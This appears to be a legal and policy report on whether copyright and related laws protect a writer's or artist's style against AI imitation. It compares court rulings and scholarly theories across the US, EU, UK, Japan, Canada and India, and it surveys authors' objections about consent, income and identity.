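Sobel suspects that the difference lies in the judges, who are trained on words, whereas an art historian can easily dissect a painting. He also notes that the more literary a text is, the harder it is to separate what it says from how it says it. Tolstoy said that to express everything he meant by a novel, he would have to write the same novel again. On a smaller scale, the officialese text kept the idea of "Nobody had ever been hanged for beet" but lost nearly everything of value in the sentence.

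Even so, rulings about prose treat style as only one part of the similarity between works. In 2004 a judge in Washington wrote that similar writing styles may add to the overall similarity of two works, but that copyright does not protect a writing style on its own. An older New York opinion, *Morse v. Fields* (1954), states that the "style and form" in which a writer presents facts is protected. But the judge was distinguishing the facts in one article from the way its author had presented them. Protecting that presentation doesn't give the author rights over the same style in later work.

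### Sobel's constellation of choices

Sobel thinks that "you can't copyright style" is close to an empty slogan, because judges tend to stop using the word "style" for anything they decide to protect. People also use the word for a whole genre (like pointillism), one artist's manner, or the look of a single picture. Nobody can own a genre, and Sobel is interested in the narrower meanings.

In those narrower senses, he argues, a style is the combined effect of many choices, each of which anyone is free to make. The painter Piet Mondrian used straight lines, right angles and primary colours, along with black, white and grey. A lawyer who examined each element of a Mondrian separately would find only techniques that anyone may use, yet most people who have seen one Mondrian can recognise another.

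Copyright can protect an original selection and arrangement of elements even if no element is protected by itself. In 2000, an appeals court upheld a verdict against the singer Michael Bolton that rested on a combination of five individually unprotectable musical elements. Sobel reasons that if this rule applies to songs, it must also apply to the combinations that people call style. On that reasoning, some styles contain protected expression, and a court has to determine how much of it the imitator took.

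Ashdown could describe her style in this way. Flat sentences, precise numbers, named weekdays, late jokes and drab workplaces are each unprotected, but few other novelists use all five together. The weakness in this argument is that Bolton's five elements came from a particular song, while Ashdown's habits are closer to instructions for writing new sentences, and the statute denies protection to any "procedure" or "method of operation". Sobel concedes that style can look like a process. He says the hard question is when a combination of unprotected elements becomes protected expression, and he expects courts to answer it case by case.

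Sobel then addresses a second objection, that a style usually runs through many works while copyright attaches to each work separately. An author normally has to name the book that somebody copied and can't complain that a text resembles her books in general. Sobel replies that courts don't always follow this rule. In 1995 a California judge stopped a Honda commercial with a tuxedoed, wisecracking hero. The judge relied on traits that James Bond had developed over sixteen films. Three years later, the appeals court in New York considered a *Seinfeld* quiz book whose 643 questions drew on 84 episodes. The court added up the copying from all the episodes instead of asking whether the book had taken too much from any one.

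Trial judges in New York have repeatedly refused to combine works in this way when the only link between them is the artist's style, as in Hayuk's case. Sobel answers that no federal appeals court has made those refusals binding precedent. He also thinks the rule would be easy to avoid. He imagines a painter who has made 500 portraits. An AI user asks for another in the same style, and the result is not substantially similar to any one of them, so the painter has no claim. If the painter had instead published all 500 in a single book and the user asked for page 501, the book would be the work, and the same image might infringe it.

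Sobel's example shows what a jury should compare, but it leaves open whether a shared style would be enough to make two works substantially similar, because he stipulates that a reasonable jury could find the new portrait substantially similar to the book. The real cases also leave this open. Bond is one character, and the *Seinfeld* episodes share a cast and a fictional world. Neither court combined unrelated stories just because the same person had written them in the same manner. Sobel also thinks the Bond decision was wrong, because the commercial merely reminded people of Bond.

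### Buccafusco's rule of form plus content

Buccafusco agrees that style is partly expression, but he wants courts to protect much less of it. He draws on the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who argued that style includes what an artist depicts as well as how. Water lilies, for example, are part of Monet's style. In Duke Law's *Professor Chris Buccafusco proposes a new way to evaluate style infringement claims* (2025), he remarks that nobody associates Monet with the modern Paris skyline, although Monet could have painted a skyline in the same dabs of colour. In the same way, Ashdown's drab workplaces are as much a part of her style as her short sentences.

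On this view, a copyrighted work combines form and content, and an imitator infringes only by taking both from a particular work. Buccafusco finds support in a 1977 decision about the McDonald's advertising characters, in which the court imagined a plaster statue of a nude. Neither a painting of a nude nor a statue of a horse would infringe it, because the painting shares only its subject and the horse shares only its form.

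This rule gives fairly clear answers for pictures. Steinberg would still win, because Columbia applied his style to nearly the same view of New York, but he could not have stopped anyone from drawing Beijing that way. A user may ask an image generator for the rapper Snoop Dogg in the style of Jean-Michel Basquiat, since Basquiat apparently never painted him. Basquiat did paint his friend Fab 5 Freddy, so a generated portrait of Freddy would have to be compared with Basquiat's. The rule would also help satirists. If the Dr. Juice book had borrowed only Dr. Seuss's rhymes and cartoonish drawing to tell the story of the Simpson trial, its publishers would not have needed a fair use defence.

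Buccafusco rejects Sobel's extension of protection from single works to groups of works. He argues that six paintings by one artist should get the same protection as six by different artists. Otherwise a productive artist would also gain rights over images that resemble the group but copy no single painting. In the Bond case, the studio that sued did not own two of the Bond films, so if a Bond style ran through the whole series, it's hard to say who owned it. Buccafusco also worries that judges reward fame. Judge Stanton gave Steinberg credit for "hallmarks" that the judge could have known only from Steinberg's other work, and an unknown illustrator with an identical drawing would have received no such credit.

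His rule still requires someone to decide how broadly to describe the content, which is the same problem as with Hand's ladder. Sobel discusses the illustrator Hollie Mengert, 32 of whose pictures a Reddit user had fed to an image model. Suppose somebody asks that model for a princess in an airport. Sobel rejects the argument that the picture can't infringe because Mengert never drew an airport. He replies that it rests only on the two things in the picture that are easiest to name and ignores everything that makes the picture look like hers.

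The officialese text keeps all the content of Ashdown's opening but none of her diction, rhythm or tone. If infringement requires copying form as well as content, a clumsy enough paraphrase might not infringe, and Salinger's biographer should perhaps have won. Buccafusco surely doesn't intend this, since he counts character and pacing among the formal features of literature and says that a copy of Harry Potter with a hero called Larry Cotter would obviously infringe. But he develops his rule mainly with pictures, and a court applying it to novels would have to decide which parts of the form a paraphraser must change.

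### The sixty-first workplace

The two theories come apart on a request for Ashdown's style on a new subject. Suppose she has also published *Early Closing*, a single book of sixty very short pieces, each about a different workplace in one small town. This is the piece about the library:

> The library closed at five. Mr Tice stayed until six. He had read four of the books and disliked three. On Monday the roof leaked. It leaked on Poetry. Nobody came forward.

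Now read the swimming-baths text again:

> The swimming baths opened at six. Mrs Oyelaran had been there since five. She owned one towel and two opinions and kept all three dry. On Thursday the boiler went. People swam anyway. It was cold, but they had paid.

The new text could pass for the sixty-first piece. Both texts give the opening hours of a public building and introduce an employee who is there outside those hours. Both also make a joke out of counting and have part of the building fail on a named day. Suppose the other fifty-nine pieces use most of these devices too, but none of them is about swimming baths.

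On Sobel's account, Ashdown could argue that the work is the whole of *Early Closing* and that the model took its particular combination of devices, even though each device is free. She might not win, but a judge following Sobel's reasoning would have no simple ground for dismissing the claim. Under Buccafusco's rule, the claim fails however exact the imitation is, because Ashdown never wrote about swimming baths, and he expressly says that authors may not claim the gaps between their works.

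His answer depends on how the judge describes the subject. If the judge describes it as "a shabby public building and the employee who can't keep away from it", the model has copied the content as well as the form. Buccafusco tells courts to stay with the literal subject. He treats Monet's roses and water lilies as different subjects, so a library and a swimming bath should count as different too. If the user had asked for a library with a leaking roof, both theories would require a close comparison with Mr Tice.

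A court today would probably reach Buccafusco's result, though it might rely on the older reasoning that Ashdown's devices are a technique. Buccafusco proposes a rule for courts to adopt, while Sobel describes what courts have already done. Sobel says he isn't endorsing their approach and acknowledges powerful arguments for narrower protection.

### What authors would lose if style had owners

The advocacy group Authors Alliance wrote *Ghibli, Ghiblification, Copyright and Style* after ChatGPT users flooded the internet with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio. It makes the practical case for leaving style unprotected. Genres and movements exist because artists share a style, and if the first Impressionist had owned Impressionism, there would have been no others. The group also predicts that if styles could be owned, companies would rush to claim them and artists would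 be afraid to work in anything similar.

Its best argument is that protecting style could hurt authors themselves. Companies often end up holding authors' copyrights. If a style came with the copyright, a publisher could stop a novelist from writing in her own style for a rival. Hayao Miyazaki had worked in animation for over twenty years before the founding of Studio Ghibli in 1985, and an earlier employer might have kept him from drawing in his own style. *Franklin Mint* shows that the risk is real, since Gilbert had to defend his right to go on painting cardinals.

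Sobel's version would protect only unusually original combinations, but even that narrower right could be used against the author who created the combination. If Ashdown had signed away the copyright in *Early Closing*, a right in that book's style would threaten her next book first, because nobody reproduces her combination as thoroughly as she does.

A recent dispute between two novelists shows how much books in the same genre can have in common, even without AI. Lynne Freeman claimed that Tracy Wolff's bestselling *Crave* series copied her unpublished paranormal romance for young adults. In March 2026 Judge McMahon ruled for the defendants, finding the books similar only in the ways that all young adult "romantasy", or romantic fantasy, is similar. Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026) reports that Freeman appealed and that the defendants, who put their legal costs at $3.4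 million, asked the court to make her post a bond for that amount. If writers could also sue over a similar style, many more writers would face legal costs like these, including some who had copied nothing.

Authors Alliance admits that the law is less clear-cut than its own position, because courts sometimes let style influence a ruling, especially when it appears with a recognisable character or scene.

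In California, style may soon count for less. Juries there consider it mainly through the intrinsic test, which compares the works' total concept and feel. Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026) reports that appeals judges sharply questioned that test in a case over a tattoo by Kat Von D, and that the full court may reconsider it. Without the test, an author like Ashdown would have to prove her case from the itemised list, and her short sentences and late jokes would be hard to fit into that list.

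## How do other legal systems draw the line?

American judges ask whether two works are substantially similar and, if so, whether the copying was fair use. Judges in the European Union, which has no general fair use defence, ask whether the defendant took anything original from the work and, if so, whether one of a fixed list of exceptions allows it. One exception covers pastiche, the open imitation of another artist's manner, so European judges have recently had to consider what imitating a style involves.

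### Taking an original part

EU law protects a text that is "the author's own intellectual creation", meaning one that reflects the author's free and creative choices. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a judgment against OpenAI by the regional court in Munich, explains that authors create by choosing, arranging and combining words, not by using a single word. A court must also be able to identify the protected thing precisely and objectively. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, refused to protect the taste of a cheese spread because taste depends on who is eating.

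Ashdown's short sentences and late jokes are certainly creative choices. But the way she writes across all her books is almost as hard to identify precisely as the taste of a food, while the 41 words that open *The Weighbridge* are easier to identify.

Copyright also covers each original part of a text, however short. In a 2009 case about Infopaq, a Danish firm that supplied clients with snippets of newspaper articles, the Court of Justice held that copying eleven words could infringe if they expressed the journalist's own intellectual creation. The test is whether a work's original elements are recognisable in the new text. The Munich judges, following an adviser to the Court of Justice, said that this depends on the details that make a work personal, not on the overall impression. A California jury does almost the reverse when it considers "total concept and feel". Scharrenberg and Sun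 (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, have tried to turn EU copyright rules into similarity scores, which they say legal experts still need to validate.

The ambassador text is therefore riskier in Munich than in New York. A European judge would look at the thirteen copied words themselves rather than measure them against the whole novel. Their description of a man who says thank you by not looking at his sister could well count as the author's own intellectual creation.

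EU law applies the same standard of originality to every kind of work. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that furniture needs no more originality than other works, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since applied that ruling to a well-known shelving system, as Taylor Wessing's *Copyright after Mio and konektra* (2026) reports. EU law has no obvious basis for treating pictures and prose differently, as American judges tend to do.

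### Parody and the mayor of Ghent

The leading European case on parody, *Deckmyn* (2014), concerned a calendar that a Flemish nationalist politician handed out. Its cover imitated the cover of a well-known comic book, which showed a man throwing coins to a crowd. The politician's version showed the mayor of Ghent throwing the coins and veiled and dark-skinned people picking them up. The Court of Justice held that a parody must evoke an existing work, be noticeably different from it, and be humorous or mocking. It left the national court to balance free expression against the interests of the comic's rights holders, which included not having their work associated with a racist message.

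In Europe, a parody doesn't have to make fun of the work it borrows from. The Dr. Juice book would not have failed there on the ground that it mocked the Simpson trial instead of Dr. Seuss. A comic story in which Connie Pask works for the user's awful boss would also have a better chance there.

### Two seconds of Kraftwerk

The definition of pastiche in EU copyright law came from a lawsuit over a drum pattern. In 1997 the producer Moses Pelham took about two seconds of "Metall auf Metall", a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk, and looped them through a hip-hop song called "Nur mir". The band sued, and the case was still going in 2021, when Germany introduced an exception for caricature, parody and pastiche. The German Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what "pastiche" meant.

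Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou answered first, in June 2025. Advocates General advise the Court, which doesn't have to follow them. According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2026), he defined a pastiche as a work that evokes an existing one by adopting its distinctive "aesthetic language", differs noticeably from it, and is meant to be recognised as an imitation. Under his definition, the artist's reason for imitating doesn't matter.

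Emiliou also denied that style is always an idea that anyone may use. The IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) quotes his view that when someone closely imitates the style of one work, the borrowed elements, though stylistic, "could still be regarded as original, especially when combined". This is close to Sobel's theory that a style can be a protected combination of free choices. But Emiliou was writing about a single work, and didn't suggest combining elements from an artist's whole career.

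The Court ruled on 14 April 2026. According to Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026), a pastiche must meet these conditions:

1. It calls one or more existing works to mind.
2. It is noticeably different from them.
3. It uses some of their characteristic elements that copyright protects.
4. It does so to conduct an "artistic or creative dialogue" with them, which people can recognise as such.

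A pastiche's dialogue with existing works can be an open imitation of their style, a tribute, a joke about them, or criticism of them. Concealed imitation and plagiarism don't qualify. Nobody has to prove the artist's intent if someone who knows the original could recognise the pastiche.

The IPKat says that the Court substantially agreed with Emiliou, but their definitions of pastiche differ in a way that probably mattered to Pelham. A Hamburg court had already found that "Nur mir" was *not* a stylistic imitation of the Kraftwerk sequence, so it would have been hard to fit within Emiliou's definition. It could meet the Court's, because stylistic imitation is only one kind of dialogue. On 3 September 2026 the German Federal Court of Justice held that the sample was a lawful pastiche. *Volltext BGH liegt vor* (Beckmann, 2026) also reports the German court's view that when copyright law allows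 a use, the owner can't normally challenge it as unfair imitation under competition law.

The pastiche defence has limits. In October 2026 the higher regional court in Frankfurt considered a song that had taken a passage from another songwriter's lyrics. The defendants called this a pastiche, but the judges said the song obviously had no artistic dialogue with the earlier one. Schlinger (2026), in *OLG Frankfurt setzt sich in Urteil mit Pastiche-Schranke auseinander*, adds that the claimant's lyrics kept their copyright even though an AI generator had produced the music for her song.

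None of this gives Ashdown a right in her style. Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* notes that the Court described pastiche, in its ordinary sense, as imitating the style of a work, an artist or a movement. But the exception is only for people who have taken something protected, and The IPKat points out that the Court did not specifically address whether imitating a style does that. The swimming-baths text needs no exception if it has taken nothing protected. The ruling is more useful to someone whose imitation also includes a little of *The Weighbridge*.

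*Pastiche or cliche*, a TechnoLlama blog post, argues that the ruling could cover much of what AI generators produce. The old objection that a machine can't intend a pastiche no longer applies, because the Court has made intention irrelevant. One of the post's examples, a llama in the style of Gustav Klimt, is an easy case because Klimt died in 1918 and his copyright has expired. A living novelist is a better test. The post cautions that a memorised passage is not a dialogue with its source, and that a text that averages thousands of books doesn't evoke any one of them. EU exceptions must also pass a "three-step test", which forbids uses that conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. Migliore (2026), in *From Sampling to Generative AI*, also sees this as a possible limit on AI pastiche. A company that sold thousands of imitation Ashdowns might fail the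 test even if each book was openly an imitation.

### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Its lawyers had typed requests as simple as "What are the lyrics of" followed by a title. Without searching the web, ChatGPT produced large parts of the lyrics, sometimes with verses it had made up. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I ruled that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics, that storing them there was itself copying, and that the German exception for text and data mining didn't cover it.

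The invented verses didn't help OpenAI. ChatGPT reproduced the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" correctly and then added a verse that isn't in the song, but the judges held that the chorus was still recognisable. They found fifteen words of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" ("Men") original enough to protect because all four lines begin with "Männer" and have the same structure, the language is as plain as a poster, and the men in the song are tough on the outside but cry in secret. Several of these are features of style, but the judges used them to explain why a particular group of words deserved protection. Other songwriters may still start four lines with the same word.

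The court's order also forbids altered versions of the lyrics, but the judges didn't have to decide a case of pure paraphrase, because the parts they examined in detail were identical to the originals except for some punctuation and spelling. With the officialese text, they would have to find Ashdown's original elements in entirely different wording. That shouldn't be too difficult, since the nineteen tonnes, the brother's odd way of saying thank you and the joke about hanging are all still there, in the same order.

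OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what they got ChatGPT to produce. To show how a user could provoke an output, it submitted a riddle of thirteen tasks, which included multiplying six by six and giving the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. Joined together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this example supported GEMA, whose own prompts had been less elaborate. Some of GEMA's tests used customised versions of ChatGPT whose instructions described them as experts that could reproduce song lyrics in full, but the judges still considered the prompts simple.

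The court held OpenAI responsible because it had chosen the training data, trained the models and designed them, while the prompts supplied no content. A user can become responsible by provoking an infringing output, but not by asking a simple question. On this reasoning, the operator would probably be liable if someone asked for a divorce story in Ashdown's manner and the model reproduced one of her sentences. A user who pastes in a page of *The Weighbridge* and asks for a paraphrase has supplied the content, and so has a much weaker claim not to be responsible.

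Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that GEMA lost on one point, when the judges dismissed its claim that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The judgment isn't final, and *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the higher regional court in Munich.

In July 2026 the Munich judges ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno. GEMA's testers had prompted Suno with a song's real lyrics, its title and a genre, but nothing about the melody, and they repeated the prompt 176 times for one song. The order in LG München I (2026) again covers altered versions. The Court of Justice has also begun to consider chatbots. IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche* (2026) describes the Court's first hearing on generative AI, in a case between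 the Hungarian publisher Like Company and Google.

### Del Boy in Britain, Popeye in Japan

The United Kingdom adopted the EU's parody and pastiche exceptions while it was a member and has kept them. The main British case on pastiche, from 2022, is about a show in which actors played Del Boy, Rodney and other characters from the BBC sitcom *Only Fools and Horses* while guests ate dinner. The company that owns the rights to the original scripts sued and won.

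The judge held that Del Boy was a literary work in his own right because the scripts gave him such specific traits, including his mangled French and get-rich schemes. The parody defence failed because imitating a comedy isn't enough to make a parody of it. The judge accepted that a pastiche may imitate a work's style or assemble pieces of several works, but the show had gone well beyond style by taking whole characters, with their back stories and catchphrases.

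Under that ruling, anyone may use Ashdown's manner, but not Connie Pask. Later courts may decide differently, because the dining show was plainly a tribute and the Court of Justice now counts tributes as a possible form of pastiche. British judges no longer have to follow the Court's decisions, but TechnoLlama expects them to find this one persuasive.

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright policy, published guidance on AI in 2024. The guidance doesn't bind judges. Under it, style is an idea, so a text that shares only an author's style doesn't infringe. A text infringes if it is similar to a work's creative expression and relies on that work. If the work was in the training data, reliance would normally be presumed, even when the user had never heard of the author.

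The guidance also discusses models trained on one creator's works. Japanese law lets developers copy works for training as long as they don't aim to let anyone enjoy the expression in those works. A developer may therefore fine-tune a model on Ashdown's novels to capture her style. But the guidance recognises that one creator's works can share creative expression as well as style, and a developer who trains a model to reproduce that shared expression loses the exemption. This limit on training is similar to Sobel's idea of a combined body of work.

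Japan protects characters less than Britain does. In a 1997 case about Popeye, Japan's Supreme Court held that a character, as an abstract personality apart from any drawing or story, is not a work under copyright law. Another writer might therefore be free to use Connie Pask's name and guilty conscience in Japan, although the scenes in which Ashdown shows them are still protected.

### Doubts in Canada and India

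Canadian courts usually treat style as an idea. CIPPIC's *In the Style of…*, an opinion piece about visual art by a student at a Canadian law clinic, argues that this is a mistake. If two painters paint the same object, their styles are the different ways they paint it, and copyright law normally treats *how* someone depicts a subject as expression. The student accepts the usual case for leaving style unprotected, but says that AI has changed the situation because human artists can't compete with a machine that produces pictures in seconds.

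The speed of imitation is a reason to worry about artists' incomes, but it doesn't show that style is expression, because a fast imitation takes no more from a painting than a slow one does. The argument from *how* is stronger, and Canadian law has some room for it. In 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada told judges to compare works as a whole instead of piece by piece, in a case about a children's television series whose hero closely resembled another creator's character in looks and personality. However, the defendants in that case had copied much more than style.

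In India, Mahajan's *'Create an Image in ____ Style'* also argues that style can't be cleanly separated from expression, particularly in pictures. Most people can tell a Studio Ghibli film from another studio's animation without being able to say how. Mahajan thinks lawyers call style unprotectable partly because they lack the words for it. Her main Indian example is an injunction that the fashion designer Rahul Mishra won in the Delhi High Court over designs showing a tigress in the Sundarbans mangrove forest. She reads it as protecting his way of drawing the scene, though she admits that the order doesn't clearly discuss style.

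The injunction is weaker evidence than Mahajan suggests. The other designer's work had the same animal in the same kind of setting, so the case resembles Steinberg's view of Manhattan, where both style and subject matched. It offers little help to a novelist whose imitator has written about something else. India's leading case on stories, a 1978 Supreme Court decision about a play and a film, leaves themes and plots free to use. The test is whether the audience would get an unmistakable impression that the later work is a copy. Mahajan doesn't want copyright in style as such, which she says would be a "legal absurdity".

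### One story in six countries' courts

Suppose a user asks for a new story in Marit Ashdown's style and receives the swimming-baths text. In all these systems, the user would probably be safe from a claim based on copyright in the text itself. The results differ more if Connie Pask, with her history at the factory, replaces Mrs Oyelaran. The table uses Germany as the example of EU law.

| Country | New people and places, Ashdown's manner | The same manner, with Connie and her history |
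|---|---|---|
| United States | Lawful | Risky, unless the story is fair use, for example as a parody of Ashdown |
| Germany | Lawful, but one original sentence copied from her could infringe | Risky, unless it is a parody or an open pastiche in dialogue with the novel |
| United Kingdom | Lawful | Probably infringes, given the ruling on Del Boy |
| Japan | Lawful | Depends on how much of Ashdown's actual storytelling comes with Connie |
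| Canada | Lawful, despite the student's argument | Risky if the story takes a substantial part of the novel, judged as a whole |
| India | Lawful, despite Mahajan's | Risky if readers would unmistakably see a copy |

The swimming-baths text is less safe if Ashdown has published *Early Closing*, the book of sixty short pieces that it closely resembles. In Germany, Emiliou's remark about imitating a single work would give Ashdown a good argument, because the sixty pieces form a single work and she could say that its combination of numbers, weekdays and late jokes is original. If a judge agreed, a user who had posted the story as an open imitation could still plead pastiche. A user who had passed it off as a lost sixty-first piece probably couldn't, because readers who knew the book would think Ashdown had written it. In Japan, the resemblance could also cause legal trouble for the developer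 if it had fine-tuned the model on *Early Closing* to produce similar pieces.

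## What do authors object to, and which laws besides copyright apply?

Copyright law would probably let anyone publish the swimming-baths text, but Marit Ashdown might still be furious about it. Authors who object to AI make at least four complaints: that companies used their books without asking, that AI is reducing their income, that other people are trading on their names, and that a machine has devalued a way of writing that took them years to develop. Many authors hold all four views, but a measure that resolves one complaint may do nothing about another.

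### Consent and income

On 27 June 2025, more than 70 authors, including Lauren Groff and Dennis Lehane, released an open letter to the big American publishers (Veltman, 2025, *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI*). In the letter, published on Lit Hub as *Against AI*, they complain that AI companies took their work "without our consent, without payment, without even the courtesy of acknowledgment". They want publishers to pledge never to release books written with AI tools built on that work, and never to invent "authors" to promote such books.

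The letter doesn't mention requests to write like a particular author. Its signers think their work went into every answer a model gives, so they would object as much to a divorce story in no particular author's style as to one in Ashdown's. Refusing all named-author requests would therefore not address their complaint about consent.

Between February and May 2025, Cambridge researcher Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published British novelists, along with 74 literary agents and people who work in fiction publishing. University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 59 percent of the novelists said they knew developers had trained AI on their work without permission or payment. The British government had proposed letting AI companies mine any text unless its author opted out, and 93 percent of the novelists said they would probably or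 definitely opt out. Of all respondents, 86 percent preferred a system in which companies ask first and pay.

Thirty-nine percent of the novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85 percent expected it to do so in future. Respondents thought romance writers were in the most danger, with 66 percent calling them "extremely threatened". The U.S. Copyright Office also used romance to illustrate market dilution.

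These figures record what novelists believe, and those who were already worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Much of the lost income also has little to do with imitation. Collett explains that most authors can't live on their novels and depend on side work such as copywriting and translation, which AI is rapidly taking over. The median British author earned £7,000 in 2022. When a company uses a chatbot to write its brochure, a novelist loses a fee, but the chatbot hasn't imitated anyone's novel. The survey can't separate that loss from the sales Ashdown might lose to imitations of Ashdown's novels. Experiments with readers can test the effect of imitation more directly.

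Competition from AI books is a more relevant worry. Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* cites media reports that AI-generated books dominate some of Amazon's bestseller categories. But a generic romance can compete for sales without resembling any particular author's work.

### Identity and voice

Some novelists in Collett's study had found books on Amazon under their names that they hadn't written. Such fakes harm readers, who don't get the author they paid for, and the real author gets the blame if the book is bad.

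The journalist Julia Angwin had a related complaint in March 2026, when she learned that Grammarly, a writing assistant, was selling editorial advice under her name. She accused it of selling "an imposter version of my hard-earned expertise", as LegalReader reports. Nilay Patel, an editor at The Verge, found that Grammarly was using his name as well. One suggestion attributed to him was to add emotional words to a headline to raise the stakes. He said in The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me* that he had never given anyone advice like that in more than 15 years as an editor. The writer Maureen Ryan was angry about money and respect. She wrote in *An open letter to Grammarly and other plagiarists, thieves and slop merchants* (2026) that talented people she knows are losing their jobs or leaving the profession, and that Grammarly's business is part of the reason.

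The historian Laura Beers was more concerned about her voice. She is one of the authors due a payment from the AI company Anthropic, which agreed in 2025 to settle a copyright lawsuit for up to $1.5 billion. She had assumed that Anthropic wanted her book for its subject, the Labour politician Ellen Wilkinson. Beers (2026), in *Thousands of AI‑written books*, describes realising that Anthropic's model Claude might also have learned how she puts a sentence together. She asked Claude for an essay "in the style of Laura Beers" and struggled to recognise herself in it. Its essay in the style of George Orwell was more convincing. She thought Orwell could well have written one of its phrases, although a line about the "statistical average" of human minds did not sound like him.

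Two prompts, judged by the person who typed them, are weak evidence of how well Claude imitates. But Beers mainly fears that the imitation doesn't have to be very good. If readers will accept something that passes the time, publishers can turn out books the way the machines do in Orwell's *1984*, where a character compares books to jam and bootlaces.

Her complaint, unlike Patel's, would remain even if nobody's name appeared, and that difference matters for any rule about imitation. Patel objects to the use of his name, which a clumsy imitation makes worse. If Ashdown's name were removed from the swimming-baths text, nobody would be borrowing her identity, but anyone who can type a prompt could still get her flat sentences and late jokes.

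The Authors Guild, in its *AI Best Practices for Authors*, tells writers not to have AI imitate another author's "unique styles, voices, or other distinctive attributes" if the imitation would harm that author's work. It adds that this could also lead to unfair competition claims. The Guild has since updated its guidance, but a news report from late July 2026 still quoted the advice about style as current.

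The Guild's guidance doesn't say where harm begins. One private divorce story hardly harms *The Weighbridge*, but ten thousand imitations on sale might. The guidance is also professional advice from writers to other writers, and it doesn't cover what a model should do when a member of the public asks for a bedtime story.

### Imitation by hand

The usual reply is that writers have always learned by imitation. As a boy, Benjamin Franklin took notes on essays in *The Spectator*, put them away for a few days, then tried to rebuild the essays from his notes and compared the results with the originals. Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked. By this report's definitions, Franklin wrote close paraphrase and Didion produced pages of verbatim overlap, but neither harmed anyone.

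Writers have also long published imitations of other writers. Max Beerbohm's *A Christmas Garland* (1912) consists of Christmas pieces in the styles of Henry James, Rudyard Kipling, Joseph Conrad and others, most of whom were still alive. Marcel Proust retold the story of one diamond swindle in the styles of Balzac, Flaubert and others. If Beerbohm did nothing wrong, it's hard to see why it would be wrong to ask a chatbot for a Christmas story in the style of Henry James.

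I think this reply works well for a single imitation but less well for a million. Beerbohm had to understand James before he could write like him, and his one book of parodies was never going to replace James's novels. Robert Brauneis, a law professor quoted in The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026), says it has never before been possible to imitate an individual creator's style so well and so cheaply. The low cost makes the complaints about income and voice more serious, though it doesn't make any one imitation more wrongful.

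The argument from learning also applies only when the user learns something. Franklin improved because he rebuilt the writing himself. A user who receives a finished story hasn't practised writing, but one who asks for three made-up examples of Ashdown's late jokes, with an explanation of each, might learn a lot.

Many users ask for an author's style for reasons other than learning, with no intent to deceive anyone. An author's name lets them request several features at once. By writing "like Marit Ashdown", a user can ask for short sentences, exact numbers, named weekdays and late jokes without being able to describe any of them. When ChatGPT began refusing such requests, one Reddit user quoted by The Next Web complained that their prompts had been very specific and had produced exactly what they wanted. A parodist needs a recognisable target, and a teacher may want two versions of one scene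 to show a class what style is.

### Authors who say yes

Some authors like the idea of AI that writes like them, as long as they control it. NPR (2024) interviewed writers who had fed AI models their own work, though one was disappointed by how far the output fell short of his style. The Authors Guild accepts that fine-tuning a model on one's own books "arguably raises fewer ethical concerns", but it still wants authors to tell readers they have used AI and notes that the underlying model was probably trained on other people's books without permission. A chatbot that refuses every request to imitate a named author would also refuse Ashdown if she asked for help in her own style, since it usually can't check who is typing.

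The philosopher John Kaag went further and licensed his own commentary to the company Rebind. He spent 30 hours recording his thoughts on Thoreau's *Walden*, and Rebind's chatbot quotes the recordings to readers as they work through the book. Kaag told Times Higher Education that Rebind contracts for such commentary and credits it (*Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*, 2026). Because readers get Kaag's actual words, this arrangement differs from licensing a machine to make up new ones in his style.

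Collett's survey suggests that many novelists would license their work on the right terms. Of those surveyed, 48 percent wanted a writers' union or similar body to negotiate AI licences for novelists collectively. A third already use AI, mostly for tasks like looking things up, but 97 percent were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels. According to the Centre for Science and Policy, Collett has also found groups of writers, mostly online, who trade prompts and recommend models to one another. Authors could sensibly sell permission to train on their books and still refuse permission to imitate their writing.

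### Laws that protect a name

Copyright does little for an author who objects to the use of her name. Other laws can help her, and none of them depends on whether style counts as expression.

In the United States, the main law besides copyright is the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. It comes from state law, so it varies by state. New York forbids using a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or "for the purposes of trade" without written consent. The person can sue for damages and for a court order to stop the use. California's statute covers anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness "on or in products", or to advertise or sell them. California courts also recognise a separate right. To enforce it, claimants have to show that the defendant used their identity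 without consent and to its own advantage, and that this injured them.

Prose style isn't on either list, and "voice" there means the sound a person makes. The closest protection for style comes from cases brought by singers. In 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford over a commercial in which one of her former backing singers imitated her, and Tom Waits later won a similar case over a corn chip advertisement. A lawyer for Ashdown could argue that her sentences identify her as surely as Midler's singing identified Midler. But both singers sued over advertisements, and no leading case extends the idea to prose. Musicians are trying to extend it further. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* describes a proposed class action that accuses the music generator Suno of exploiting musicians' "identifying attributes".

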